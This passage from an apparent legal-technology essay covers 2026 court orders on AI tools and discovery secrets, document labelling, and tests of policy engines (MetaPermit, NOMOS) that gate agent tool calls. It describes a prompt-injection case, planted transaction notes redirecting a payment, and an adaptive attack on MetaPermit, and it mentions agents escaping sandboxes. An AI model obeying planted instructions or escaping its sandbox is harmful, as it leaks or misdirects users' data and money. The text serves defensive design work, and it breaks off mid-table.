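The provider has had the licence since step 3. Refusing the email at step 5 keeps the royalty rate from the general counsel but can't take the text back from the provider. The check has to come before the document enters the context:

```
forbid  anyone, open or search, any document
  unless  document has is_AEO and document.is_AEO == false
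  unless  the model's provider is in case.approved_AI
```

The engine must apply this test to every search result before the model receives any of them. The check itself can also disclose sensitive text. If the firm uses a second company's model to scan documents for such text, that company receives it too.

A Kansas judge took up this question on 2 December 2026 in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark suit without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and let Codex, OpenAI's agent, read that folder while it worked on his case. The protective order required anyone who intended to "submit" confidential material to an AI tool to certify three safeguards in writing before doing so: deletion, no access by unauthorised people, and a secure environment.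 Tillman had certified none of these and argued that he had never uploaded anything, although he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report.

Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland found that Tillman had broken the order. At an earlier conference, she had said she could not believe, "under any read of the English language," that giving Codex access to all the documents was not submitting them. Tillman asked her to add a definition that would count an AI program's intentional retrieval or review of a local file as submission. She thought this was unnecessary and pointed out that the definition would have covered his own conduct anyway.

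Her remark at the conference was about the agent's access to files, not which ones it opened. A firm bound by a similar clause would be safer keeping the opponent's files out of any folder the agent can reach than relying on a rule to stop the agent from opening them.

The *Tillman* ruling depended on the word "submit" in a clause written for AI, and either side may still file objections with the district judge. Most older orders restrict "disclosure" and don't mention AI. The closest authority on those orders is a footnote in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. The order there prohibited disclosure in any fashion outside a few listed circumstances, and Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell wrote that sending material to an AI provider that stores it "may violate" the order. Her warning isn't a holding, but a firm would be unwise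 to ignore it when handling an opponent's trade secrets.

### Whether the provider is a tool or a recipient

One counterargument is that an AI model is a tool, like a word processor, so entering a document into it is not disclosure. Some judges have accepted part of this argument. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a Michigan magistrate judge called AI programs "tools, not persons" and held that a woman representing herself had not waived protection for her litigation work by using ChatGPT.

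But *Warner* addressed a different question, whether a litigant had lost protection for her own work product. That generally happens when she discloses it to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and OpenAI wasn't her adversary. Under a protective order, the question is whether the material has gone to anyone outside the permitted group. *Morgan* applies both tests and reaches different results. Judge Dominguez Braswell held that using AI doesn't automatically forfeit protection for a litigant's own work, comparing it to the way Gmail handles millions of people's messages. But she restricted which of the other side's information the litigant could give an AI tool.

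The law is less settled for privileged advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York found no privilege in a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI platform, partly because the platform's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and share them with third parties. The defendant had acted without his lawyers. A law firm's agent is in a much stronger position if it works for counsel under a contract that forbids such training and sharing, but *Heppner* is still a good reason to check the provider before the agent also opens privileged files.

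Under the Northern District of California's template, an AI provider might qualify to receive AEO material as a "Professional Vendor". The definition includes companies that organise, store or retrieve data in any medium, along with their employees and subcontractors. But the vendor must sign an undertaking, under penalty of perjury, to obey the order and submit to the court's jurisdiction. An ordinary online subscription doesn't include that signature, so a firm relying on this route should get it or the designating side's written consent.

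A firm that runs the model on its own machines mostly avoids the question of whether the AI provider is a recipient, because no outside company receives the text. The order in a particular case may still require the other side to approve the software, as a plaintiff in Texas learned in December.

### The orders of 2026

Judges and litigants have started to write AI into protective orders instead of arguing about what "disclose" means. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counted at least five federal district courts that had issued or analysed such provisions between 2025 and early 2026. Four orders from 2026 show the range:

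| Case | Agreed or contested | Material covered | AI tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jeffries v. Harcros* (D. Kan., 25 March) | Contested | Everything produced in discovery | Closed tools, after written notice |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (D. Colo., 30 March) | Both sides wanted a clause but disputed its wording | Confidential information | Those whose provider's contract meets the court's criteria |
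| Consumer case (D. Colo., reported in October) | Criteria agreed, approval of each new tool contested | Confidential information | Those that meet the agreed criteria |
| *Air-Evac v. Aetna* (D. Conn., 4 November) | Agreed | Designated material | Secure e-discovery platforms and certain enterprise tools |

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, people who live within three miles of a Kansas City chemical plant allege that its emissions poisoned the area. The original protective order restricted AI use only for confidential information, which the parties could put into secure tools if they deleted it at the end of the case. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, that left them free to put everything else into public tools. The defendants asked the court to extend the restrictions to all discovery material.

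The plaintiffs objected that this was an overbroad "umbrella" order that infringed the First Amendment. They also argued that being unable to use open AI tools on unprotected documents would raise their costs, according to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools* (2026). Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell sided with the defendants. According to Akin Gump, she accepted that nobody can practically retrieve data once a public tool has trained on it, and that gathering a mass of discovery documents in one place could expose critical infrastructure or violate American and European privacy law. She also expected companies to produce documents more freely if they weren't worried about where those documents would end up.

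The retrieval argument is strong for tools that train on what users type in, and much weaker for tools that don't. The order is consistent with this, since it still allows closed tools. Law360's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026) reports that the parties must give written notice before using any AI tool on discovery material.

The usual deny rule, which looks for a confidentiality label, also fails under *Jeffries*. It would let the agent pass every unmarked document to a public model, which the order forbids. The rule has to test whether the opponent produced the document in this case, however it is marked.

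In *Morgan*, a manager representing himself sued his former employer for discrimination, and both sides seemed to be using AI. The judge rejected both sides' wording and wrote her own. Nobody may put confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract:

- forbids it to store or use inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids it to disclose them to third parties, except where the service can't work otherwise and the third party accepts equally protective obligations;
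- lets the user have all the confidential information deleted on request.

Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written documentation of these terms.

The later Colorado ruling, which the National Law Review reported in October 2026, came in a consumer dispute where the parties had already agreed on similar criteria. The defendants also wanted to require opposing counsel's consent and a formal amendment to the protective order each time a party adopted a new AI tool. The magistrate judge refused, because competent lawyers could compare a new tool with the agreed criteria without returning to court every time a firm updated its software. The judge also rejected the plaintiff's argument that AI is no riskier than cloud storage, writing that the opacity of AI systems "changes the calculus when someone else's data is at stake."

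*Air-Evac*, an agreed order, bans uploads of designated material to generative AI with two exceptions, according to Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026). One covers secure e-discovery platforms that only the case's attorneys can access, and the other covers enterprise tools that don't train on the data, retain it or disclose it to third parties. The parties agreed that any other upload counts as a disclosure to a third party, a point *Morgan*'s footnote had qualified with "may". The order also treats prompts, outputs and logs as protected work product, subject to the usual disclosures about experts. This matters to a firm whose engine logs its agent's actions in detail.

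An agreed order is good evidence of terms that both sides' lawyers could accept, but weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a party that objected, since nobody argued the other side. The contested rulings give reasons, but they don't bind judges in other cases. A court's own rules may also apply regardless of what the parties propose. In *Litton v. Roblox*, a California magistrate judge rejected the defendants' AI amendments to the model order because his standing order already dealt with AI tools, according to Cimplifi's *Stepping Up to the Plate*.

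### Naming tools or setting criteria

An order can name the tools it allows or bans, or it can set criteria that a tool must meet. Names are easier to check but go out of date. V2X's proposed clause in *Morgan* listed Bard, which Google had already renamed Gemini. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* recommends criteria for this reason.

Some orders instead let the side that produced the material approve each piece of software. In a Texas patent case, the Swedish company Sectra wanted to examine source code from Cisco and Fortinet with AI tools including Cline, Ollama and Qwen. It argued that nothing could leak because the computers had no internet connection. Law360's *No AI Review Of Code In Cisco, Fortinet IP Case, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Robert Schroeder refused the request on 4 December. The defendants had cited recent incidents in which AI agents got onto the internet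 without authorisation and hacked other systems, and the judge agreed there was a risk that the tools might "break out of the sandbox".

That risk seems small on a computer with no outside connection. But the order let the producing party approve the review software, so the judge only had to decide whether the objections were unreasonable. Sectra would have had a better argument under the Colorado criteria, because a model running on an isolated machine has no provider that could train on the code or pass it on.

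Criteria have their own weaknesses. *Morgan*'s clause covers any "analytical" AI tool, which may include document-review software that litigators already use, and a contractual right to deletion doesn't ensure that deletion happens. The requirements also differ between orders. A provider that never trains on inputs, but keeps them for 30 days to look for abuse and deletes them sooner if asked, would probably satisfy *Morgan* but fail the enterprise exception in *Air-Evac*, which forbids retention. Duane Morris advises lawyers to check the service for logging, backups and access by support staff, and not to assume that an enterprise subscription is enough.

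A lawyer has to decide whether a contract meets the order's criteria and then add the service to the case's approved list, because a policy engine can't make that judgment. The engine therefore enforces even a criteria-based order as a list of names. Under the Colorado ruling, the firm's own lawyer can update that list, while Sectra needed its opponents' approval. Each entry should identify the particular service and its settings, because one company may sell both a consumer chatbot that trains on conversations and a business version that doesn't.

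### Litigants who can't afford the approved tools

The main objection to these criteria is that free and cheap tools fail them. In *Morgan*, Judge Dominguez Braswell expected her clause to rule out most if not all mainstream low-cost AI for confidential material. She acknowledged that someone without a lawyer may not be able to afford the enterprise accounts that comply, though V2X's law firm presumably could.

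As partial remedies, she warned the parties against marking too much as confidential and left the plaintiff free to use any AI tool for work that doesn't involve confidential information. *Jeffries* removes much of that freedom, because its ban on public tools covers every document produced in discovery. Paying for a better account may not solve the problem either. Tillman said he had used at least a Business-level ChatGPT account throughout, but he still couldn't certify what happened in the provider's backup systems.

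The objection is serious, but the tool saves the litigant money while putting someone else's secrets at risk. A model running on the litigant's own computer would avoid most of the conflict, if the order allows it and the litigant can set it up.

### After a mistaken disclosure

The Northern District of California's template sets out what a party must do once it learns that protected material has gone to the wrong place, "by inadvertence or otherwise". It must immediately:

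- notify the designating side in writing;
- use its best efforts to retrieve all unauthorised copies;
- inform the recipients of the order's terms;
- ask them to sign the undertaking.

The firm can do all of this in an afternoon if the general counsel received the summary, but it is harder if an AI provider did. The firm can request deletion, but it may be unable to confirm that every backup is gone, and if the provider has trained on the text, *Jeffries* suggests that retrieval is practically impossible. The firm's notice also needs to identify what the provider received. A log of sent emails won't show that, so the engine should record every document it allowed into a model's context and which provider ran the model.

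The two cases with a possible or proven AI breach, *Morgan* and *Jeffries*, suggest how a court may respond. In *Morgan*, the judge gave the plaintiff ten days to name any AI platform he had used on confidential information, and gave V2X ten more to state whether it wanted further relief. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) noted in June that neither case had settled the full consequences of a violation.

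In December, the judge in *Tillman* permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files where his AI tools couldn't access them, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike his AI-assisted filings. A law firm might face harsher sanctions, especially if it delayed telling the other side. In the Samsung case, the failure to notify Apple was one of the reasons for the sanctions.

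## Document labels and the errors they pass on

The rules so far test facts such as whether a document is AEO. The engine usually gets these facts from a label rather than from the licence agreement itself. A label is machine-readable data recording the document's designation or permitted readers, and the engine treats it as true. If the label is wrong, the engine makes the same wrong decision every time, and its log shows nothing unusual.

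### From a stamp to a database field

Under the Northern District of California's patent template, the side that produces a document puts the AEO legend on each page that contains protected material. A rule can't test a stamp on a picture of a page, so somebody has to turn the legend into data. In a large case the steps are roughly these:

1. The opponent's vendor converts the licence agreement into page images and stamps each one with the legend and a Bates number, a serial number that identifies the page.
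2. The vendor makes a separate text file so that lawyers can search the document.
3. The vendor fills in a load file, which has an entry for each document and may include a "Confidentiality" field.
4. The receiving firm imports everything into its document database.
5. The firm's software copies the field into the label that the engine tests.

The legend can get lost at several of these steps. The *ESI Protocol Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, which governs electronic documents in a class action, requires the legend on the page images. But the text file for an email or other electronic document comes from the original file, where available, and the original has no stamp. An agent that works from the text could read the whole licence agreement without seeing the words "Attorneys' Eyes Only".

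The data field is less reliable than the stamp. Under the Massachusetts order, the designation "shall" appear on the image but only "should" appear in the load file. *Pretrial Order No. 95* (2019), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in a generic-drug price-fixing case, requires the Confidentiality field only if applicable and "reasonably and technically possible". An empty field therefore doesn't prove that a document is unrestricted. Under the Massachusetts order, a side keeps all its protection even if it fails to follow the labelling procedure.

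Both orders generally have the parties hand over spreadsheets as working files, which have no page to stamp. The Pennsylvania order puts the legend on a separate placeholder page. The Massachusetts order also puts it in the file name, as does an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida (2025), which gives the example "ABC00000002_Confidential". If an agent saves a copy as "royalty rates", the copy's name no longer includes the designation.

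Even a field that survives may not contain the words a rule looks for. Proskauer Rose (2026), the law firm defending New York-Presbyterian Hospital in an antitrust suit, proposed an order whose top tier is "Highly Confidential". In-house counsel can't see that tier, so it works much like AEO, but a rule that searches for "Attorneys' Eyes Only" would miss it. A rule that searches for "Confidential" would also catch the lower tier, which in-house counsel may see after signing the undertaking. Someone who has read the order has to match its tiers to the engine's labels.

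### Partly restricted documents

The California template requires the producing side to designate only the material that qualifies. If only part of a page qualifies, that side must mark the part and specify its level of protection. A load file normally has one Confidentiality value for the whole document, so a 40-page contract with one AEO paragraph will probably be labeled AEO. This is safe, but the engine will also block the other 39 pages from going to the client. The firm could make a redacted copy with its own label, although the Samsung leak began with a faulty redaction.

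A harmless covering email and its Attorneys' Eyes Only attachment are separate documents in the database, with separate labels. If the agent forwards them together, a rule that tests only the email's label will let both through. The rule has to test the label of every file in the message.

### Designations that change

A deposition transcript, the record of a witness's sworn testimony before trial, can be AEO before anyone has decided which parts are secret. Under the template, a side can reserve up to 21 days to identify the protected testimony, and everyone must treat the whole transcript as AEO during that time unless the parties agree otherwise. An agent that summarises it for the general counsel on day 3 breaks the order, even if no page is stamped.

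After the 21 days, only the testimony that somebody designated is restricted. Before it releases the transcript, the firm has to check whether a designation arrived. It must check the exhibits separately, because using the AEO licence agreement at a deposition doesn't change its designation.

If an opponent forgets to stamp a document but corrects the mistake in time, the omission alone doesn't waive protection, and the receiving side must make reasonable efforts to treat the document as AEO. However, the agent may have already quoted the document in an email to the client before the correction.

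The correction also has to reach the engine. An opponent can send it as an overlay, a data file that updates entries already in the database. The Pennsylvania order requires overlays for information about whose files a document came from. But if the engine keeps its own copy of the labels, updating the database won't change its decisions, so it is safer for the engine to look up the current label at each call.

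Designations can also end. The receiving side may challenge one by giving written notice, and the two sides must begin talks within 14 days. If the talks fail, the designating side must ask the judge to keep the restriction. Its deadline is 21 days after the notice or 14 days after the two sides agree they are deadlocked, whichever comes first. If it misses the deadline, the designation lapses automatically; otherwise, the document stays AEO until the judge rules.

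After a successful challenge to an AEO designation, the old page images still have the stamp. A model that relied on the stamp would keep withholding a document that the client is now entitled to see.

### Recalled privileged documents

When an opponent recalls a privileged document that it produced by mistake, paragraph (b)(5)(B) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires the receiving side to return, sequester or destroy the document and any copies, and to take reasonable steps to retrieve what it has already passed on. The receiving side may also give the material to the judge under seal for a decision on the privilege claim.

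The AEO label is too weak for a recalled document because it lets the firm's own lawyers and experts read the document. The document needs a separate "recalled" label and a policy rule that stops the agent from opening, searching or exporting it. If the firm wants to contest the claim, a lawyer can submit the document to the judge by hand. The legal rule on recalled documents covers the "information" as well as the document, so the firm should also look for the agent's summaries, saved notes and search-index entries.

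A firm can make the same mistake with its own client's documents. Suppose the agent assembles files for the opponent and includes a privileged memo that had no label. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a disclosure in a federal proceeding doesn't waive the privilege if:

- it was inadvertent;
- the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it;
- the holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify it.

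A firm that let a model assign privilege labels and never checked a sample might struggle to meet the second condition. EDRM's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026) cites a case, reported in February 2025, in which a party lost the privilege because it hadn't shown that its precautions were reasonable.

Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can avoid this by ordering that disclosures connected with the case don't waive privilege. The order also binds other federal and state proceedings, whereas an agreement without a court order binds only the parties who made it. Such an order can apply "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party", according to the rule's explanatory note, quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers*. In *San Diego Coastkeeper*, an example from McGuireWoods' *How Does a Rule 502(d) Order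 Work?*, the court expected a shortened privilege review and deemed any disclosure of privileged documents inadvertent.

A firm whose agent helps to produce documents should ask the court for a Rule 502(d) order. The opponent's lawyers will still remember any privileged memo they have read, though, and the order doesn't excuse leaking the opponent's AEO material, because Rule 502 covers only privilege and lawyers' work product.

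### Labels written by a model

A firm with a million unlabelled documents will be tempted to have a language model label them. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested this on an invented medical clinic. They hand-wrote labels for 105 documents, including lab reports, insurance claims and employment contracts, and then had a model generate the documents' text to match. They also invented 24 requesters, of whom ten were patients, eight were doctors or nurses, and six worked in billing, HR or IT. Pairing every requester with every document gave 2,520 decisions.

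A gate written in ordinary code controlled the agent's access to the documents. It read each document's label but not the document itself or the wording of the request. It allowed access only if the requester's role was valid in the current setting and was on the document's list of permitted readers. For a document about a particular person, such as a patient's chart, the requester also had to be assigned to that person. The gate refused all other requests, so it worked as an allow-list.

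With the handwritten labels, the gate permitted 259 requests and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. Correct code should make no errors, so the test mainly checked that any later errors would come from the labels.

Thornton and colleagues then had models write the labels. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, and general guidance on which staff handle which records. It chose one of seven sensitivity tiers, such as "public" or "clinical_sensitive", and listed the roles that could read the document. The table shows each model's first run, except for the last column, which compares five runs on identical inputs.

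| Model | Correct tier | Correct list of readers | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8 without extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
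| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were fairly good at identifying tiers, but most were much worse at identifying lists of readers. The team restored the correct value of one field at a time and found that errors in the reader lists caused every wrongly permitted request. GPT-5.4, which was best at tiers and worst at lists, caused the fewest leaks but also blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests (39%).

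A list was scored as wrong if it had even one extra or missing role. Many extra roles did no harm, because the gate still required the requester to be assigned to the patient. This helps explain how GPT-5.4 got 77% of its lists wrong but caused only nine leaks.

The differences between runs are harder to excuse. Opus 4.8 would have wrongly permitted between 34 and 57 requests, depending on which run the clinic kept. A majority vote over five runs would still have wrongly permitted 33. For Sonnet 5, the majority vote would have wrongly permitted 66, more than any of its single runs. Larger models weren't reliably better.

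Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's content shows what it is about, but not who has permission to see it. A lab report may reveal a diagnosis, but somebody at the clinic has to decide whether nurses can read it.

This explanation fits the gap between tiers and lists, though the experiment has two limits. The policy used nine different lists of readers, and the models had only general guidance, so they sometimes had to guess at decisions they hadn't been given. The team also had only one annotator, so it couldn't separate model errors from reasonable disagreement. Neither limit explains why the same model gave inconsistent answers.

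In a second test, which had no gate, the models decided directly whether HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, permitted, prohibited or didn't apply to each of 214 disclosures from court cases. GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.8%, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Twenty cases is a small sample, and each model had only one run. Still, the models were given the recipient and purpose of each disclosure, so missing information probably isn't the only problem.

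### How far this applies to AEO documents

AEO labels avoid part of the clinic's problem. The designation serves as the sensitivity tier, and the opponent has normally already stamped it on the page, so a model that can see the page image only has to copy it. The approved recipients aren't on the page, but they are mostly the same for every AEO document in the case. The engine can therefore take the case and designation from the label and look up the recipients in a list the lawyers maintain. Nobody has to write a new list for each document, which is the task the models did badly.

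The finding applies fully if a firm asks a model who may see the licence agreement. Nothing in the agreement shows whether an expert has signed the undertaking or whether the opponent has objected. One category of recipient in the template does vary by document. It includes the document's author and anyone who has already received it. For an email, a model could suggest names from the header, but it couldn't identify who saw a printed copy.

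A model could also go wrong by judging whether a document seems secret enough to be AEO. Proskauer Rose's proposed order would let each side initially mark everything it produces "Highly Confidential". The firm argued that reviewing each document just for confidentiality would delay the case and add to its cost. It also argued that the Justice Department wanted to designate its own investigative file in bulk, including public documents. Under such an order, in-house counsel could be barred from seeing an internal cafeteria menu, even though a model would reasonably judge it harmless. The California template prohibits mass designation, so labels applied under it should match the content better.

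### MetaPermit and attributes a model can infer

Models may do better when the answer is in material they can see. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five questions about each tool call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear?
- Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
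- Do the call's arguments fit the request?

The model picks each answer from a short fixed set. An ordered list of rules then permits or refuses the call, and refuses it if no rule matches. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but an attacker, Eve, has planted a note in the transaction records with instructions to pay her instead. Sending money serves Alice's goal, but Eve's account doesn't fit Alice's request, so the engine refuses the payment and returns the reason to the agent, which then pays Bob.

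Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer, more open-ended tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to zero, but it also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 62.4% to 50.1%. With two other defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard, the agent completed about 42%. With a second model, MiniMax-M2.7, no attack led to a malicious tool call. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks still succeeded, down from 9%.

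Most of the lost work was in open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn's shopping tasks, Qwen3-235B's completion rate fell from 45% to 9%, which would be a serious problem for a firm whose lawyers give their agents equally varied work.

The team also tried to defeat the rules directly by giving the engine 95 malicious calls, with a prompt that showed the model the rules and the answers that would get the call approved. The prompt changed some of the model's answers, most often the one about risk, but the engine blocked all 95 calls.

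MetaPermit's decisions were still inconsistent. When the team ran 50 queries 20 times each, the five answers were identical in every run for only 6% of the queries. The final decision was identical in every run for 42%, because different answers can lead to the same decision. For a model that replied only "permit" or "deny", the figure was 32%. The fixed rules made decisions more consistent, but 42% is too low for enforcing a court order.

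MetaPermit would probably also permit the email to the general counsel. Its rules allow a clear and necessary call even when the risk is high. Here the partner clearly asked for the email, and the agent chose the right tool and the requested address. The rules check whether the agent is doing what the user wants, but in this case the user's own request leads to the breach. The design allows new attributes, so a firm could add one for whether the recipient is on the approved list, but its value should come from the case records, not the model.

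MetaPermit could still protect a document that has lost its label. If planted text told the agent to email a stranger an unlabelled copy of the licence, a rule that checks for the AEO label would allow it, but MetaPermit would probably refuse because nobody had asked for that recipient.

### Documents with no label

Suppose one engine has a simple deny-list that refuses to send the client anything labelled AEO, and another has an allow-list that permits only documents labelled "unrestricted". They would treat an email to the general counsel as follows:

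| Attached document | Deny-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| AEO, correctly labelled | Refuse | Refuse |
| AEO, no label | Permit, a breach | Refuse |
| Harmless, no label | Permit | Refuse, over-blocking |
| AEO, wrongly labelled "unrestricted" | Permit, a breach | Permit, a breach |

The allow-list is safer when labels are missing, and its mistakes are easier to find because a partner who can't send a harmless document will complain, while a leak may go unnoticed for months. The deny-list can provide the same protection if it refuses any document without a label, as in version B of the earlier AEO rule.

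Neither a deny-list nor an allow-list engine can detect a false label. Using a model to fill in every missing label could therefore make an allow-list less safe, because the engine would release any AEO document that the model wrongly marked "unrestricted", whereas it would have refused the same document unlabelled.

A better remedy is to treat unlabelled documents as AEO until somebody reviews them. The Northern District of California's template does this for transcripts during the 21-day period, and for documents that one side inspects before choosing which to have copied. The reviewing lawyers can work with the material at once, but their client can't see it until the review is done.

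AEO treatment is not strict enough for the client's own files. An unlabelled memo might be privileged, and the AEO rule would let the agent send it to an expert or file it with the court. Until someone checks the memo, the engine should apply both the AEO and the privilege rules, so that only the client's outside lawyers can receive it.

Reviewing a million documents in advance would be expensive, but the firm can wait to review each one until the agent tries to send it to somebody else. Under a similar proposal from Proskauer Rose, a party that wants to show a document to someone the initial designation excludes asks for a final designation, and the other side has 14 days to give one or the protection lapses. Inside the firm, though, an unreviewed document should stay restricted however long the review takes, since a lawyer's delay doesn't change what the court order requires.

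A lawyer would have to check at most twelve documents for the summary to the general counsel. A model could draft the descriptive parts of each label, and the lawyer would confirm the designation and the permitted readers. Thornton and colleagues recommend a similar division of work but haven't tested it, so nobody yet knows how often a busy lawyer would approve a wrong draft.

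## Turning a court order into rules and testing them

A correct label identifies the licence agreement as AEO, but the engine also needs a record of who may receive it. The rules so far use a list called AEO_approved for this. Somebody has to decide who goes on the list by applying the conditions in the protective order's disclosure clause.

### The disclosure clause, condition by condition

Some of the conditions in the Northern District of California's patent template are facts that software can check, and others are judgments that a lawyer has to record:

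| Condition in the order | Fact or judgment | What the engine reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outside counsel of record in this lawsuit | Fact | The law firms that have appeared for the client |
| Signed undertaking | Fact | The signed form and its date |
| 14 days since the firm delivered its request | Fact | The delivery date |
| No written objection | Fact, but possibly in someone's inbox | A lawyer's entry after checking |
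| Expert has never worked for a party or a party's competitor | Partly judgment, since someone must decide who competes | A lawyer's entry |
| Disclosure is "reasonably necessary" | Judgment | A lawyer's entry |
| House counsel has no part in competitive decision-making | Judgment | A lawyer's entry |
| Court order or opponent's written permission | Fact, once someone has read it | An entry naming the document and recipient |

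Under the order, outside counsel's employees must sign the undertaking, but outside counsel and the judge don't have to. A rule that requires a signature from every recipient would stop the agent from sending the agreement to the partner's own co-counsel.

The single approved list also turns out to be too coarse for experts. The firm's request to the other side must identify the general categories of AEO information it wants to show the expert, and clearance covers only that material. An economist whom the plaintiff has cleared to see licence terms may not see its product plans. The condition for experts therefore looks more like this:

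```
an expert may receive an AEO document when
    expert.signed_undertaking == true
    document.category is in expert.requested_categories
    today is more than 14 days after expert.request_delivered
    a lawyer on the case has confirmed: no objection
    a lawyer on the case has confirmed: meets the definition of expert
    a lawyer on the case has confirmed: reasonably needs this category
```

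All six lines must hold, and a missing value counts as a failure. The date line stops a lawyer from clearing the expert too early. If the plaintiff consents in writing on day 3, the firm records that as a separate exception.

The record of each judgment should include the name of the lawyer who made it, the date, the material it covers and the reasons. The firm has already written down most of this for house counsel, because its request must describe the person's current and reasonably foreseeable duties in enough detail to show whether they include making competitive decisions.

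These judgments can go out of date, for example if the in-house lawyer becomes head of pricing or the expert takes a job with a competitor. A drafting note in the template suggests that parties may want to require house counsel to report changes in their duties. The engine won't detect such changes, so each entry needs a date by which a lawyer must renew it.

A firm could ask a lawyer to judge necessity for every document. This would follow the order most closely, but it would bring back the approval fatigue the engine was meant to avoid. Judging necessity once for each person and category seems a fair compromise, since the request to the other side already uses categories.

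### How NOMOS compiles a policy

A lawyer could translate one order this way in an afternoon, but a firm with hundreds of cases, each with a slightly different order, will want a language model to write the first draft. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a compiler that does this for company policies and measured what goes wrong, but they didn't test it on court orders.

A NOMOS rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards, and the policy sentence it came from. The model can pick conditions only from a vocabulary that a person prepares in advance. The person also fills in two tables, one listing the tools that can satisfy each condition and the other listing the arguments each condition reads. Yu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 34 entries for three customer-service domains.

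A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true. Like versions A and B of the AEO rule, the two types differ when a fact is missing. The prohibition lets the call through, and the precondition stops it. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation or authorisation.

The compiler works in four passes:

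1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. EXTRACT has a language model propose rules for each clause, always in the form "block when" followed by a condition. Ordinary code then works out whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version that left the wording free, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. The model does the whole job five times, and a rule needs a majority of the five to survive.
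3. RESOLVE checks each candidate rule against the list of tools and the two tables, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a model. While the agent is working, ordinary code evaluates the rules using facts from tool results and the user's messages. It doesn't use the agent's claims, so planted text can't get a payment approved by making the agent report that the user agreed.

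RESOLVE found these faults in the candidate rules for an airline and a retailer:

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Rule demands confirmation for tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
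| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

The last fault concerns the retailer's policy that the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that look up a customer's identity, so nobody could have logged in. RESOLVE removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest. A law firm could make the same mistake by blocking every tool until someone records the expert's undertaking, including the tool used to record it.

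The percentages count candidates from all five runs, so the same mistake can appear several times. A better measure of the danger is how many faulty rules would have reached the agent without the checks. When Yu and colleagues switched RESOLVE off for a fresh set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake on the airline policy, so using a better model probably isn't enough.

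RESOLVE looks for this kind of deadlock one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs. It also can't detect when a working rule doesn't match its clause. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks all changes to the flights on a basic economy booking. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and the policy lets basic economy passengers upgrade if they keep their flights, so the rule wrongly refused some upgrades. Similarly, a sentence in a protective order can have an exception two paragraphs later.

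### Results on τ²-bench

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy, and the benchmark then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. Yu and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, using gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. They counted how many of the agent's state-changing calls, such as cancelling a booking, broke the policy. A separate set of hand-written rules did the counting, so NOMOS wasn't marking its own work.

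| | Airline, no engine | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no engine | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
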